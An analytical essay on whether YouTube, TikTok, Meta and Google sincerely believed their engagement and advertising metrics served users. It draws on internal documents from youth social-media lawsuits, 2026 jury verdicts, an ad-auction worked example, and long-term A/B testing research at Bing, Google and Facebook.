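*Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) collects internal YouTube documents from the American lawsuits over social media and young people. Most of the documents released so far support the plaintiffs' case. In one, a senior engineer wrote that maximizing watch time had meant "essentially ignoring the initial intention the user had".

The clearest example is autoplay, which starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. YouTube made it the default in 2015, expecting watch time to rise, and it rose 8% on desktop computers and 4% overall. Executives called it the most impactful launch in the company's history. Internal research later found that autoplay's share of watch time roughly doubled at night. The argument that people watch what they value is weakest for autoplay, because it adds minutes that nobody chose, including some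 that play to people who have fallen asleep. In 2021, YouTube turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17.

YouTube also asked young users about regret. Strategy documents from 2019 report that about 13% regretted how long they had stayed on YouTube, and 30% said it had cut into their sleep. A team that wanted to avoid bad news probably wouldn't have asked. But in a discussion of goals for 2025, staff wrote that they didn't know whether the reminders to take a break or go to bed "work" and "haven't looked too deeply", though YouTube had measured the effect of autoplay on watch time to the percentage point.

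Goodrow defended the billion-hour goal in a Los Angeles courtroom in February 2026. The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports that he told jurors YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value, and that it regards endless scrolling as a failure. The plaintiff's lawyer pointed out that Goodrow's pay rose with the share price. ABA Journal's *On witness stand, YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6 hours daily on platforms* reports that he also called his own children's five to six hours a day on the platforms "very good" for them. If he sees watch time as a measure of value, he can sincerely say that the billion-hour goal was about value.

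YouTube's lawyer told the jury that the plaintiff had averaged 29 minutes a day on the site over five years (Fortune, 2026). In March, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and assigned YouTube 30% of the responsibility.

### A screen-time tool that could cut screen time by 5%

TikTok has relied more on the idea that users are in control. In a guide for parents, it says it helps people "understand and control how they spend their time". It offers a dashboard of time spent, videos that suggest a break, and Family Pairing, which lets parents manage a teenager's use. In March 2023, it introduced a 60-minute daily limit, on by default for everyone under 18. According to Fortune (2023), TikTok said it chose the limit after consulting academic research and experts at Boston Children's Hospital. When the hour is up, a teenager must enter the passcode shown on the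 screen, 1234, to continue.

The internal evidence comes mainly from complaints by American states, whose lawyers chose the quotations. Kentucky blacked out much of its complaint, but a reporter could still read the text underneath, as Louisville Public Media's *AG Coleman sues TikTok* (2024) explains. A judge then sealed the document. Massachusetts quotes many similar documents in its own complaint.

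A September 2021 request for approval of TikTok's dashboard set a guardrail of "a maximum 5% drop in stay time" for minors, at the direction of senior leaders. The staff who wrote the request expected no significant effect, since the dashboard would only make people more aware of their use. TikTok later confirmed that the dashboard had not changed minors' use.

Guardrail metrics usually catch side effects such as crashes, but this one limited how far a screen-time tool could reduce screen time, so a tool that worked well would have failed its test. Still, 5% is a large effect for a single feature, and managers may have seen the number as generous. They allowed a larger drop for the 60-minute limit. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that the company planned to revisit the design only if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%.

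In TikTok's experiment, the prompts reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, or 1.4%. Reaching the advertised 60 minutes would have required a 45% cut. Kentucky says TikTok had expected and approved a larger drop but did not revisit the design to make the tool more effective. By comparison, the limits that Allcott and colleagues gave adults, which most could not override immediately, reduced use by 22 minutes a day.

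*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) gives a figure more favourable to TikTok, citing a plaintiffs' expert who put the measured effect of the screen-time tools at about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Neither source explains why the two figures differ, but they could cover different tools or groups of users. Even with a 15-minute cut, the average teenager in the first experiment would still spend more than an hour and a half a day on TikTok.

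According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, an internal TikTok presentation from January 2023 listed three measures of success for the 60-minute limit. The first was greater public trust in TikTok as a result of media coverage, and none of the three was less time on the app. A policy director said in an internal meeting that the take-a-break videos were "a good talking point" with policymakers but "not altogether effective". When the company was designing a button to reset a user's recommendations, a manager asked staff for ways to add friction that might limit its use. Others then had to work out how to limit adoption "by design" and still "credibly claim externally" that TikTok was addressing its critics' concerns. These remarks are harder to explain as honest error than anything in Goodrow's testimony.

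Alex Haurek, a TikTok spokesman, replied that the Kentucky complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He said TikTok had introduced its default limit and other protections voluntarily and stood by them. The company later made a more substantive argument when it added new wellbeing tools in November 2025, saying that its review of academic work had found that excessively restrictive tools can harm teenagers (Gülen, 2025). The University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025) also describes research suggesting that well-meant efforts to curb use can backfire with less sceptical users.

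These are reasons to design limits carefully and test them. They would explain TikTok's earlier choices more convincingly if staff had given them at the time. In the documents the states quote, the stated reasons for caution are mostly retention, time on the app and revenue, though only TikTok knows what the rest of its files contain.

### The case for relevant advertisements

The problem is sharper in advertising, because advertisers pay for the advertisements that users see. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote in 1998 that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be biased towards advertisers and against consumers. After Google began selling advertisements, it defended them on the grounds of relevance. In its list of principles, *Ten things we know to be true*, Google maintains that advertisements can provide useful information "if, and only if" they are relevant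 to what the person wants to find. Zuckerberg argued similarly in The Wall Street Journal in 2019 that people who are going to see advertisements anyway want them to be relevant.

Much of this is true. Someone with a burst pipe is glad to see a plumber's advertisement, and a small firm can reach her without paying to reach everyone else. But in his version, Zuckerberg compares relevant advertisements with irrelevant ones. It doesn't follow that people are better off with more advertisements, or that whatever they click on is good for them.

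Companies build relevance into the auctions that decide which advertisement each person sees. Details differ, but Meta publicly describes a score of roughly this form:

score = (bid per click × predicted chance of a click) + *w* × (value to the user)

The first part is the money the company can expect from showing the advertisement. A seller that cared only about revenue would still predict clicks, because an advertisement that nobody clicks on earns nothing. Ranking by predicted clicks as well as bids therefore doesn't show that a company cares about users. Only the last term can favour an advertisement that brings in less money.

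In a hypothetical auction, advertisements for a diet pill and a pair of running shoes compete for one space. The pill's maker bids $2 a click and would get 30 clicks from 1,000 views, so its bid is worth $60. The shoe shop bids $1 a click and would get 40 clicks, so its bid is worth $40. The company running the auction estimates that 1,000 views of the pill advertisement cost users $10 in wasted money and worry, while 1,000 views of the shoe advertisement benefit them by $5. As in many such auctions, the winner pays the least it could have bid and still won.

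| Weight on user value (*w*) | Pill's score | Shoes' score | Winner | Winner pays per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | Pill | $40 |
| 1 | 50 | 45 | Pill | $55 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | Shoes | $30 |

With a weight of 1, people see the same bad advertisement as before, but the company earns $15 more because the pill's maker must pay more to overcome its handicap. The shoes win only if the weight exceeds 1⅓, and the company's revenue then drops. A team that tuned the weight for short-run revenue would stop raising it just before users began to benefit. Real auctions have many bidders, so revenue would change less abruptly. A company may also gain later if people learn to trust its advertisements. Even so, a term for user value in the formula is not evidence that users benefit, because that depends on the weight and on what the term measures.

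Google's guidance to advertisers lists expected clicks, relevance to the search and the experience of the page behind the link. Meta looks at feedback, such as people hiding an advertisement, and at signs of low quality, such as sensational language. These measures mostly capture reactions to the advertisement or the page rather than whether the product works, which buyers find out later.

The company also sets the weights, and neither users nor advertisers can see them. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His ruling describes a method called "squashing", in which Google adjusted a measure of quality to raise prices. Google narrowed the gap in predicted clicks between the leading advertisement and its rivals, so the leader paid more. Google argued that its advertisements had also become more valuable.

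### Google's missing queries

The same case made public a dispute inside Google over whether more searching was a good thing. In February 2019, the company's advertising managers declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem, because search revenue was falling behind target. The shortfall was partly due to queries growing more slowly than forecast.

Ben Gomes, who ran search, objected to treating the number of queries as the goal. He wrote that his team could easily raise it in the short term "in user negative ways", for example by turning off spelling correction or improvements to ranking. A person who gets a bad answer has to search again, as Microsoft's Bing team found in its experiments. Gomes thought it was fine to aspire to more queries and users, but he worried that search was becoming more involved with advertising than was good for the product.

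Later that spring, Jerry Dischler, a senior advertising executive, asked colleagues to help close the gap in queries and revenue. He warned of missed sales quotas and a fall in the share price. He also wrote that he didn't want the message to be that they were acting because the advertising team needed revenue.

The emails show that the head of search understood how queries could rise while users were worse off, and said so to colleagues who needed query numbers to grow. They don't prove that Google made its results worse. When the writer Ed Zitron argued in *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (2024) that it had, Google called his claim about a March 2019 ranking update baseless speculation. It said that the update was designed to improve quality and that its advertising systems do not affect its unpaid results.

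### Scams that passed for relevant

Fraudulent advertisements are the hardest case for the relevance argument, because people click on them believing they are real. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (November 2025) that, according to internal documents, Meta had projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In another document, Meta estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day.

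According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged other suspected scammers more to win an auction, which Meta says is meant to make them less competitive. In the auction above, if the extra charge were too small to change the winner, it would raise Meta's revenue from the scam. People who clicked on scam advertisements were also likely to see more of them, because the software treated a click as a sign of interest. A system that predicts clicks correctly will show another fake investment to someone who has just fallen for one.

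Reuters also reported that Meta had a limit much like TikTok's. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million.

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10% estimate rough and said it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he did not give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. The documents included plans to reduce the share of revenue from such advertisements. Even if the true share was half the estimate, Meta would have earned around $8 billion from advertisements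 that are hard to defend as useful to the people who saw them.

### Whose choice counts as evidence

The arguments from revealed preference, relevance and user control all depend on people's choices being evidence that a product is good for them. That inference is safest when people know what they are choosing. A viewer can tell within a few minutes whether a comedy is funny, so watch time is decent evidence about comedies. It is poor evidence that a third hour of viewing is good for someone, because the effect on the next day is easy to ignore. A click on an advertisement is weaker evidence still, because it comes before the person knows what she will get. The best evidence of an advertisement's relevance would be refunds, complaints and whether people would buy again, most of which companies have to make an effort to collect.

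The argument from user control is hard to reconcile with revealed preference. A company that offers people help to watch less has accepted that some of their watching is not what they want, so it can't cite the same minutes as proof that they value the product. Control could still be a good answer if the tools were easy to find and worked, and a company can check both.

TikTok tracked how many people used its screen-time tools. Chapman and Steinberg report that between 20% and 59% of users, depending on the account, had told the company they wanted more of these tools. From January 2024 to January 2025, about 1.5% had turned on break reminders, which they had to find in the settings. The daily limit, which was on by default, had an adoption rate of 77% to 91%. Most people probably left both settings as TikTok had set them, so neither rate is good evidence of whether they wanted help.

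## Was it self-deception, honest error or knowing concealment?

An executive can sincerely think that Instagram is good for people and also know that it keeps some teenagers up at night. The first is a judgment about the whole product and the second is a fact about some of its users, so a company can be honest about one and misleading about the other. Much of the argument over what technology companies believed confuses the two. The most damaging internal documents mostly concern particular harms, while the companies mostly defend their products' overall effect in public.

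### Four explanations against the documents

Honest error, motivated reasoning, strategic ignorance and knowing concealment each account for part of the record.

| Explanation | Documents that fit it best | Documents that fit it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Facebook's survey of over 69,000 people before it set the MSI weights; YouTube's reasons for preferring watch time to clicks | Anna Stepanov's memo, in which a fix for harmful reshares depended on its cost in MSI |
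| Motivated reasoning | Facebook's public use of favourable answers from a survey whose method it criticized; the reasons for stopping Project Mercury | Ben Gomes's emails at Google, which explain plainly how his team could raise queries by making search worse |
| Strategic ignorance | Jason Sattizahn's account of a lawyer who told him to remove questions about emotions | The BEEF survey and Meta's later studies of teenagers |
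| Knowing concealment | TikTok messages about limiting a tool's use while telling outsiders that it answered their criticism | Arguments among Meta's staff over whether Mercury's result was real |

Motivated reasoning explains Meta's general claim that its products are good for people better than honest error does. The company's objections to its own research were often sound, but it raised them mainly against unfavorable findings. YouTube was closer to honest error at first, although Cristos Goodrow thought longer viewing meant happier viewers "by definition".

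Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument when he testified in Los Angeles in February 2026. According to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he asked why anyone would keep using a product "if people feel like they're not having a good experience". A defendant has an obvious reason to say this, but the argument also matches how Facebook staff judged the feed in 2018, when they defended ranking in a presentation on the grounds that usage dropped without it.

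Strategic ignorance seems to have affected some research topics more than others. Sattizahn says that lawyers tightened their control of research after the 2021 leak. Yet the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes an August 2022 Meta presentation, "Late Night Use". In it, staff estimated that 18.3% of the teenagers using Instagram in a week showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours that probably cut into their sleep. Meta is unlikely to have calculated these figures if it was determined not to know about compulsive use, though it could still have avoided other questions.

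The best evidence of knowing concealment comes from TikTok. If the states' quotations are fair, TikTok staff publicly promoted screen-time tools that they privately thought did little. They couldn't claim scientific uncertainty, because they had measured the effect themselves. Meta's nearest parallel is its statement to the Senate that it could not determine whether greater use among teenage girls correlated with depression. The statement was deceptive if the people who wrote it knew what Meta's data could show, but they may have been policy staff who had never seen the research.

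### Who believed what

Researchers, product teams, executives and lawyers see different evidence and are responsible for different results, so there may be no single answer to what "Meta" believed. Researchers came closest to accepting that the products did harm, and several said so in writing.

Product teams had the most reason to confuse the metric with the goal, and a manager could go years without seeing clear evidence that a successful launch had hurt anyone.

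Executives saw more of the bad news, usually in summary. Zuckerberg received an email reporting that 55% of surveyed users had a mild form of problematic use. Staff also prepared a slide for him reporting that Project Daisy had not changed overall wellbeing. Someone who read both could accept that there was a problem and conclude that an obvious remedy had failed. A document addressed to executives is good evidence that they could have known its contents, but weaker evidence of how they interpreted it.

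Lawyers consider how a document would look to a jury, whether or not they think the product does harm. They may advise against a study even if they expect it to find no harm. A company can therefore remain ignorant for legal reasons without any individual trying to avoid the truth.

### The case that leaders knew, and the reply

After a New Mexico jury ruled against Meta in March 2026, the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said that executives had known their products harmed children, disregarded their own employees' warnings and lied to the public (JURIST, *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*, 2026). Plaintiffs can argue this without showing that anyone at Meta thought Instagram was bad overall. Witnesses in the trial described a 2018 internal report that called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like".

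The court also quotes a May 2020 presentation, "Teen Fundamentals". It explained that the part of the brain that handles judgment and foresight is still immature in teenagers, which makes them "very vulnerable". It called approval and acceptance "huge rewards for teens" and said that likes, comments and notifications keep them coming back. A diagram showed that fewer notifications would lead to fewer sessions and less time spent. As the plaintiffs read it, Meta's staff had described a weakness and how to exploit it, and the company carried on.

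Meta can reply that a phrase on a slide is one employee's opinion, and that anyone who serves teenagers, including a school, has reason to study what motivates them. Lee (2026), in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, reports that Meta executives acknowledged "problematic use" in court without accepting that social media addiction exists. Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company invests in safety because it is right and good for business, and an executive could sincerely believe both. The court that ruled against Meta also found that its platforms help people keep in touch, find others like themselves and promote small businesses, so there is some evidence for the belief that the platforms do more good than harm.

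The plaintiffs have good evidence that people at Meta understood the risk, but it is weaker evidence that leaders disbelieved their general claims about the product. Sincere belief in the product's overall value doesn't excuse misleading statements about the risk, though. The New Mexico court found that Meta's published prevalence figures did not adequately inform the public about the risks to young users. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, had testified that the figures reflect what Meta can detect rather than how common the problems are.

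### How unsettled is the science on teenagers?

If scientists still disagree about whether social media harms the average teenager, an executive could have doubted the harm in good faith. Meta's experts in New Mexico, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. The psychologist Candice Odgers, one of the best-known academic sceptics, has argued that teenagers who already have problems may use social media differently from their peers. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing.

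The psychologist Jean Twenge testified for the state that most studies following teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people who cut back feel less lonely and depressed. Zachary Ward, a health science expert and another state witness, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students, adjusting for other influences the survey recorded. He estimated that 1 in 10 children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of all those with a problem.

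These estimates are closer than they sound. In a simplified example, half of all teenagers are heavy users. A mental health problem affects 45% of light users and 51% of heavy users, so heavy use explains just under 0.4% of the variation in who has one. If heavy use caused the whole difference, 3 teenagers in 100 would have a problem because of it. Ward's estimate would require a larger difference, such as 38% of light users and 58% of heavy users. On these assumptions, the sceptics' figure and Ward's differ by a factor of about three.

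The deeper disagreement is over cause. A survey taken at one time can't show whether heavy use made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turned to their phones, and Ward could adjust only for factors the survey covered. The court thought Meta's experts had looked at the evidence too narrowly, and it found that Meta's platforms were a substantial contributing factor in the state's youth mental health crisis. But courts have to rule on the evidence they have, so scientists can reasonably still doubt that the platforms were a cause.

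The uncertainty helps the companies less than one might expect. It gave Meta as much reason not to say that Instagram helps teenagers in general as not to say that it harms them. It also has little bearing on narrower questions that a company can answer with its own experiments, such as whether autoplay keeps people watching at night.

### Would honest leaders have acted differently?

On a structural view, what the builders believed hardly matters, because companies keep the metrics and promote the people that bring growth. Suppose a team tries 100 changes in a year, half of which help users and half of which harm them. Engagement rises with 20 of the helpful changes and 30 of the harmful ones. If the team ships every change that raises engagement, 30 of the 50 it ships are harmful, whether or not its members believe they are helping users.

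The best support for this view is that companies with different beliefs behaved so similarly. Facebook talked about interaction and TikTok about control, but managers at both limited how much a protective measure could reduce use. Competition adds to the pressure, because if one company gave up an hour of teenagers' time, a rival might gain it. The New Mexico court cited a 2024 survey in which 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57% used TikTok and 50% used Instagram.

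Still, people with authority had some freedom to accept a loss, and sometimes did. YouTube kept a change that demoted tabloid-style videos, even though watch time was down, because its team thought the change was right. In the example of the 100 changes, someone who doubted that engagement was good for users could have insisted on checking the 50 candidates before shipping them, while a believer would have seen no need. The structural view explains well why a convenient belief survives in a company, but it doesn't explain why the company would make the same decisions if people stopped believing it.

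### What the juries were asked

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensatory and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible. The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) asked whether Meta knew or should reasonably have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous for minors, and the jury answered yes. Desmarais, in *Meta and YouTube made addictive products that harmed young people*, reported that each company "knew", omitting the possibility that it only should have known.

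Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so a company can be negligent even if it sincerely believes in its product, just as a driver who believes the road is clear can be negligent for not looking. The finding is therefore compatible with all four explanations, including an honest error that more care would have prevented. Daily Journal reported a 10 to 2 split on negligence.

The punitive damages are better evidence of what the companies believed. On a second *Verdict Form*, the jury found clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". Under California's model instruction (Justia, *CACI No. 3945. Punitive Damages*), malice can mean despicable conduct by someone who is aware of the probable danger and deliberately fails to avoid it. Punitive damages also depend on what officers, directors or managing agents authorized or approved,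 so a junior researcher's knowledge would not be enough.

If the jury applied that definition, it rejected honest error, and probably also rejected the idea that leaders had talked themselves out of seeing the danger. But someone can knowingly tolerate a danger without lying about it, and can still believe that the product does good overall. The form doesn't show which of the three grounds the jurors chose.

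In June, the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from a group that represents the plaintiff, quotes her as finding substantial evidence of "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of Instagram's young users. Substantial evidence means enough for a reasonable jury to reach that conclusion, which is weaker than a finding by the judge herself that leaders knew. Meta argues that the case tries to get around legal protections for speech and for sites that host other people's posts, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

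The New Mexico verdict sounds more damning than the one in Los Angeles a day later, but its $375 million penalty comes from counting affected users once for each claim, not from counting lies. The jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. It imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. The judge had told jurors to count the young people who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. According to MLex, they found 37,500 violations on one claim and reached a similar finding on a second, which doubled the fine.

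New Mexico law also defines "knowingly" broadly. Under the New Mexico Supreme Court's model jury instruction *Knowingly; definition* (2022), a company makes a false statement knowingly if it should have discovered the truth through reasonable diligence. The second claim was that Meta had wilfully committed an unconscionable practice, which is a stronger finding. But much of the case concerned sexual exploitation, users under 13 and posts about suicide, so the verdict is weak evidence of whether leaders believed that more use made people better off.

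In August, the court ruled that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance and ordered it to pay a further $567 million towards state programmes (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*). In October, Hendricks (2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*) still counted both awards in the state's total against Meta. The judgment cites testimony that Meta was aware that addiction and problematic use were "a concern on the platform", but this does not show that Meta accepted that the platform was the cause.

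A separate New Mexico case better shows how a state can prove knowing deception. In September, jurors found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about subjects including privacy and hate speech, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. A judge then ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. Hendricks reports that Facebook had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified them about only two apps out of thousands. The judge found that the company continued to make such promises after its employees warned that it couldn't keep them.

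ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026) reported that Meta says it will appeal and that its chief legal officer called the lawsuit an attempt to tax speech. Someone inside a company can check a promise about notifications by counting the notifications, but a claim about wellbeing is much harder to check, which leaves more room for sincere mistakes.

Other cases produced no finding about belief because Meta settled them. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with 47 states in August. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that it settled with another teenager during her trial.

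### What leaked documents can prove

Leaks and lawsuits can make harm findings look more common than they are in a company's research. Suppose a company runs 100 studies and 20 find harm. If whistleblowers and plaintiffs release 10 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80, then 71% of the public studies find harm, compared with 20% of all the studies. The real selection could be weaker or stronger. "Teen Fundamentals" drew on nearly 80 of Meta's own product studies by May 2020, while the largest public collection lists 31 studies from 2018 to 2024. Many of the studies behind "Teen Fundamentals" probably had nothing to do with harm, but outsiders can't check.

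One authentic leaked message can prove that a particular person knew something, even if other messages stay private, although the replies to it might change its meaning. Leaked documents are weakest as evidence of motivated reasoning, the explanation that seems to fit Meta best, because a selection made up mostly of bad news can't show how the same people treated good news.

Trials correct some of this because companies can submit their own documents, and "Late Night Use" was a defence exhibit. But defence lawyers choose their exhibits too, and may hold back a favourable study if parts of it would hurt their client. Hindsight also affects how people read the evidence. Anyone who knows about the lawsuits will notice the word "addictive" in a 2018 report, but an executive at the time may have read it among many other warnings, some about problems that never occurred.

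### What would separate the explanations

The best way to distinguish honest error from motivated reasoning would be to list all of Meta's wellbeing studies, with the date and result of each and whether the company stopped, repeated or published it. Independent reviewers could then grade the methods without seeing the results. If Meta had been more likely to stop studies that found harm than equally flawed studies that found benefit, scientific caution would not explain the difference. The notes from the decision to end Mercury would be a good place to start, because they could show whether anyone proposed measuring participants' expectations and why the company didn't measure them.

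The most useful evidence for knowing concealment would be the drafts of Meta's statement to the Senate and a record of who reviewed them and what data on depression among teenage girls the reviewers had seen. For strategic ignorance, it would be rejected research proposals and the legal advice about them, though lawyers can often keep that advice out of court as privileged.

The structural view needs a different test. Researchers could compare how companies' products changed after a new leader took over and after the target metric changed. If product decisions changed with the metric but not with the leader, that would be good evidence that leaders' beliefs mattered little.

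## Which practices have changed a company's mind about its metrics?

Product teams are used to having A/B tests prove them wrong. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were designed to improve. But an ordinary A/B test only corrects beliefs about a feature's effect on the metric. To find out whether the metric itself is any good, companies have tried longer experiments, surveys and research teams with some independence. In August 2026, Meta also agreed to an outside auditor.

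### The bug that raised revenue

During one experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave people very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more advertisements, which now looked better than the results beside them. Bing's executives judged its progress partly by its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a great success by those measures. People on many projects had incentives to raise both.

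Kohavi and his co-authors explained the result by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month and make two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If worse results push queries per session up to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000. If people then start going elsewhere and each user's sessions drop from 10 to 8, the total falls to 17,600. A short test would show the initial increase but could easily end before the drop in sessions.

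The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't be the target. A drop in queries per session is usually good if people find what they came for, but queries per session also drops when they give up. Kohavi and colleagues instead made sessions per user a key part of Bing's target, because satisfied users come back more often.

The new metric was harder to use. For several of Bing's main metrics, including sessions per user, running a test for longer did not make the estimate more precise, so a small loss could go unnoticed. Bing still seems to have kept the correction. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of a later textbook by Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu, describes Bing as weighing revenue against measures of user experience that include sessions per user. In the chapter's example, revenue rose dramatically while the user measures did not get significantly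 worse, though sessions per user is noisy enough that the test could have missed a small loss.

Sessions per user is still a measure of engagement. It works well for search because people arrive with a task and can easily try another search engine if they can't complete it. It works less well for a feed that people open out of habit.

### Waiting for users to learn

At Google, the mistaken belief was that the extra revenue from showing more advertisements would last. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied "ads blindness", users learning to ignore advertisements, and its opposite, "sightedness".

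A page with more advertisements gets a different number of clicks straight away, so Google's researchers had to separate this immediate effect from what people learned over time. They gave one group the changed page for a long period while another kept the usual page, and then gave both groups the same page. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned. In a second experiment, the researchers compared people who got the change every day with a new group given it each day, who had little chance to learn from it. They also built a model to predict the learned effect from things a short test can measure, such as the relevance of the advertisements, so that teams didn't have to wait months for every decision.

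A company can earn more by showing fewer advertisements. Suppose it shows four on each page of results and people click on each of them 5% of the time, which makes 20 clicks per 100 pages. If it keeps only the best two and people click on those 8% of the time, it gets 16 clicks and, at the same price per click, loses a fifth of its revenue. Over the next year, people may learn that the site's advertisements are worth reading. If that raises the rate to 10.5%, the company gets 21 clicks and earns more than it did with four advertisements.

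Google found that showing fewer advertisements reduced revenue at first but increased it in the long run, and it halved advertising on mobile devices, according to *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research. The researchers also reported large gains in measures of user experience. Mobile searches were then a small part of Google's business, so cutting advertisements was less risky than it would be today.

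The method can only detect harm that users notice and learn from. People learn to skip irrelevant advertisements, but someone who can't tell that an investment offer is a fraud has no reason to stop clicking on similar ones until she has lost money. Showing fewer advertisements also isn't always better for users. In a field experiment on a search engine, Sahni and Zhang found that people who saw more advertisements were more satisfied with the service.

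Google did not apply the lesson to its other metrics either. Four years after the study appeared, the company's advertising managers were pressing Ben Gomes's search team to increase the number of queries, over his objections.

### A year with fewer notifications

Facebook's data scientists ran a similar test on notifications. Sending only a few made people more satisfied, but they used Facebook less. In a post that *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes, the data scientists say they suspected the trade-off was avoidable and kept the experiment going for a year. Use gradually recovered, and by the end the people who got fewer notifications had started opening the app without being prompted and were using Facebook more.

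A diagram in Meta's "Teen Fundamentals" presentation linked fewer notifications to less use, which is probably right over a few weeks. In the longer test, Facebook users as a whole used Facebook more when they got fewer notifications, though teenagers on Instagram may respond differently.

Instagram's engineers took a more cautious approach to the same problem. To send fewer daily digests of other people's stories, they used machine learning to find active users who would probably see the stories anyway (Meta, 2022). People who came only because of the notifications kept getting them, since cutting those risked "a decline in user engagement". This spared some people an interruption with almost no downside for the company, but the people who kept getting notifications may be the ones least interested in returning.

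### Asking people what they value

Surveys about individual posts correct a different belief, that people value whatever they click on. The workshop report by Cunningham and colleagues found that engagement ranking keeps people coming back, but platforms can retain more users by adding other signals, such as predicted survey answers and ratings of a post's quality. Another useful signal is "diverse engagement", meaning approval from people who usually disagree. A post liked by supporters of both main parties is less likely to be an insult than one liked by only one side.

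Surveys also work better when they ask about something specific. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes rarely have a detectable effect on overall wellbeing but can change how often people report specific experiences, such as harassment. A team that wants evidence within a month is therefore more likely to get it from questions like those in Instagram's BEEF survey than from a question about life satisfaction. Few people use controls such as a "show me less" button, but the choices people make with them match survey answers fairly well.

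Large platforms now commonly survey users about posts, but how much the answers change a feed depends on the weight they get, as with the term for user value in an advertising auction, and on how the team chooses that weight. If a platform keeps a survey signal only when it improves retention, retention is still the goal and the survey is just a better way of reaching it. Users then benefit from the survey only when its results align with retention. The *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, in which some reordered feeds reduced use on Facebook and Reddit, suggests that the two sometimes conflict.

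### Posts that were "bad for the world"

In 2020, Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", according to a New York Times report that November based on internal documents and interviews with staff. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad for the world, which alarmed some employees. A team then trained software to predict which posts users would rate that way, and moved those posts down the feed.

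The first version reduced the number of objectionable posts people saw, but people also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," staff wrote in an internal summary. In a second version, the team demoted more posts, but less strongly. People saw more objectionable posts than in the first version, but sessions and time spent no longer fell, and the company approved this version.

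Bing had adopted sessions per user to stop teams from making search worse. Facebook used nearly the same metric, and because of it rejected the stronger version of a change that its own team thought improved the feed. A fall in sessions at Bing would probably mean that people had failed to find what they wanted, but at Facebook it could mean either that the feed had become dull or that people had one fewer reason to get angry and check for replies.

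Facebook had good reason to be cautious. People might call an accurate report of a massacre bad for the world and still want to see it, and a post can be bad for the world without being bad for its reader. Even the weaker version was better than doing nothing. But staff could have tested these objections by asking people whether they missed the demoted posts. According to the summary, the team tried a different approach because sessions fell.

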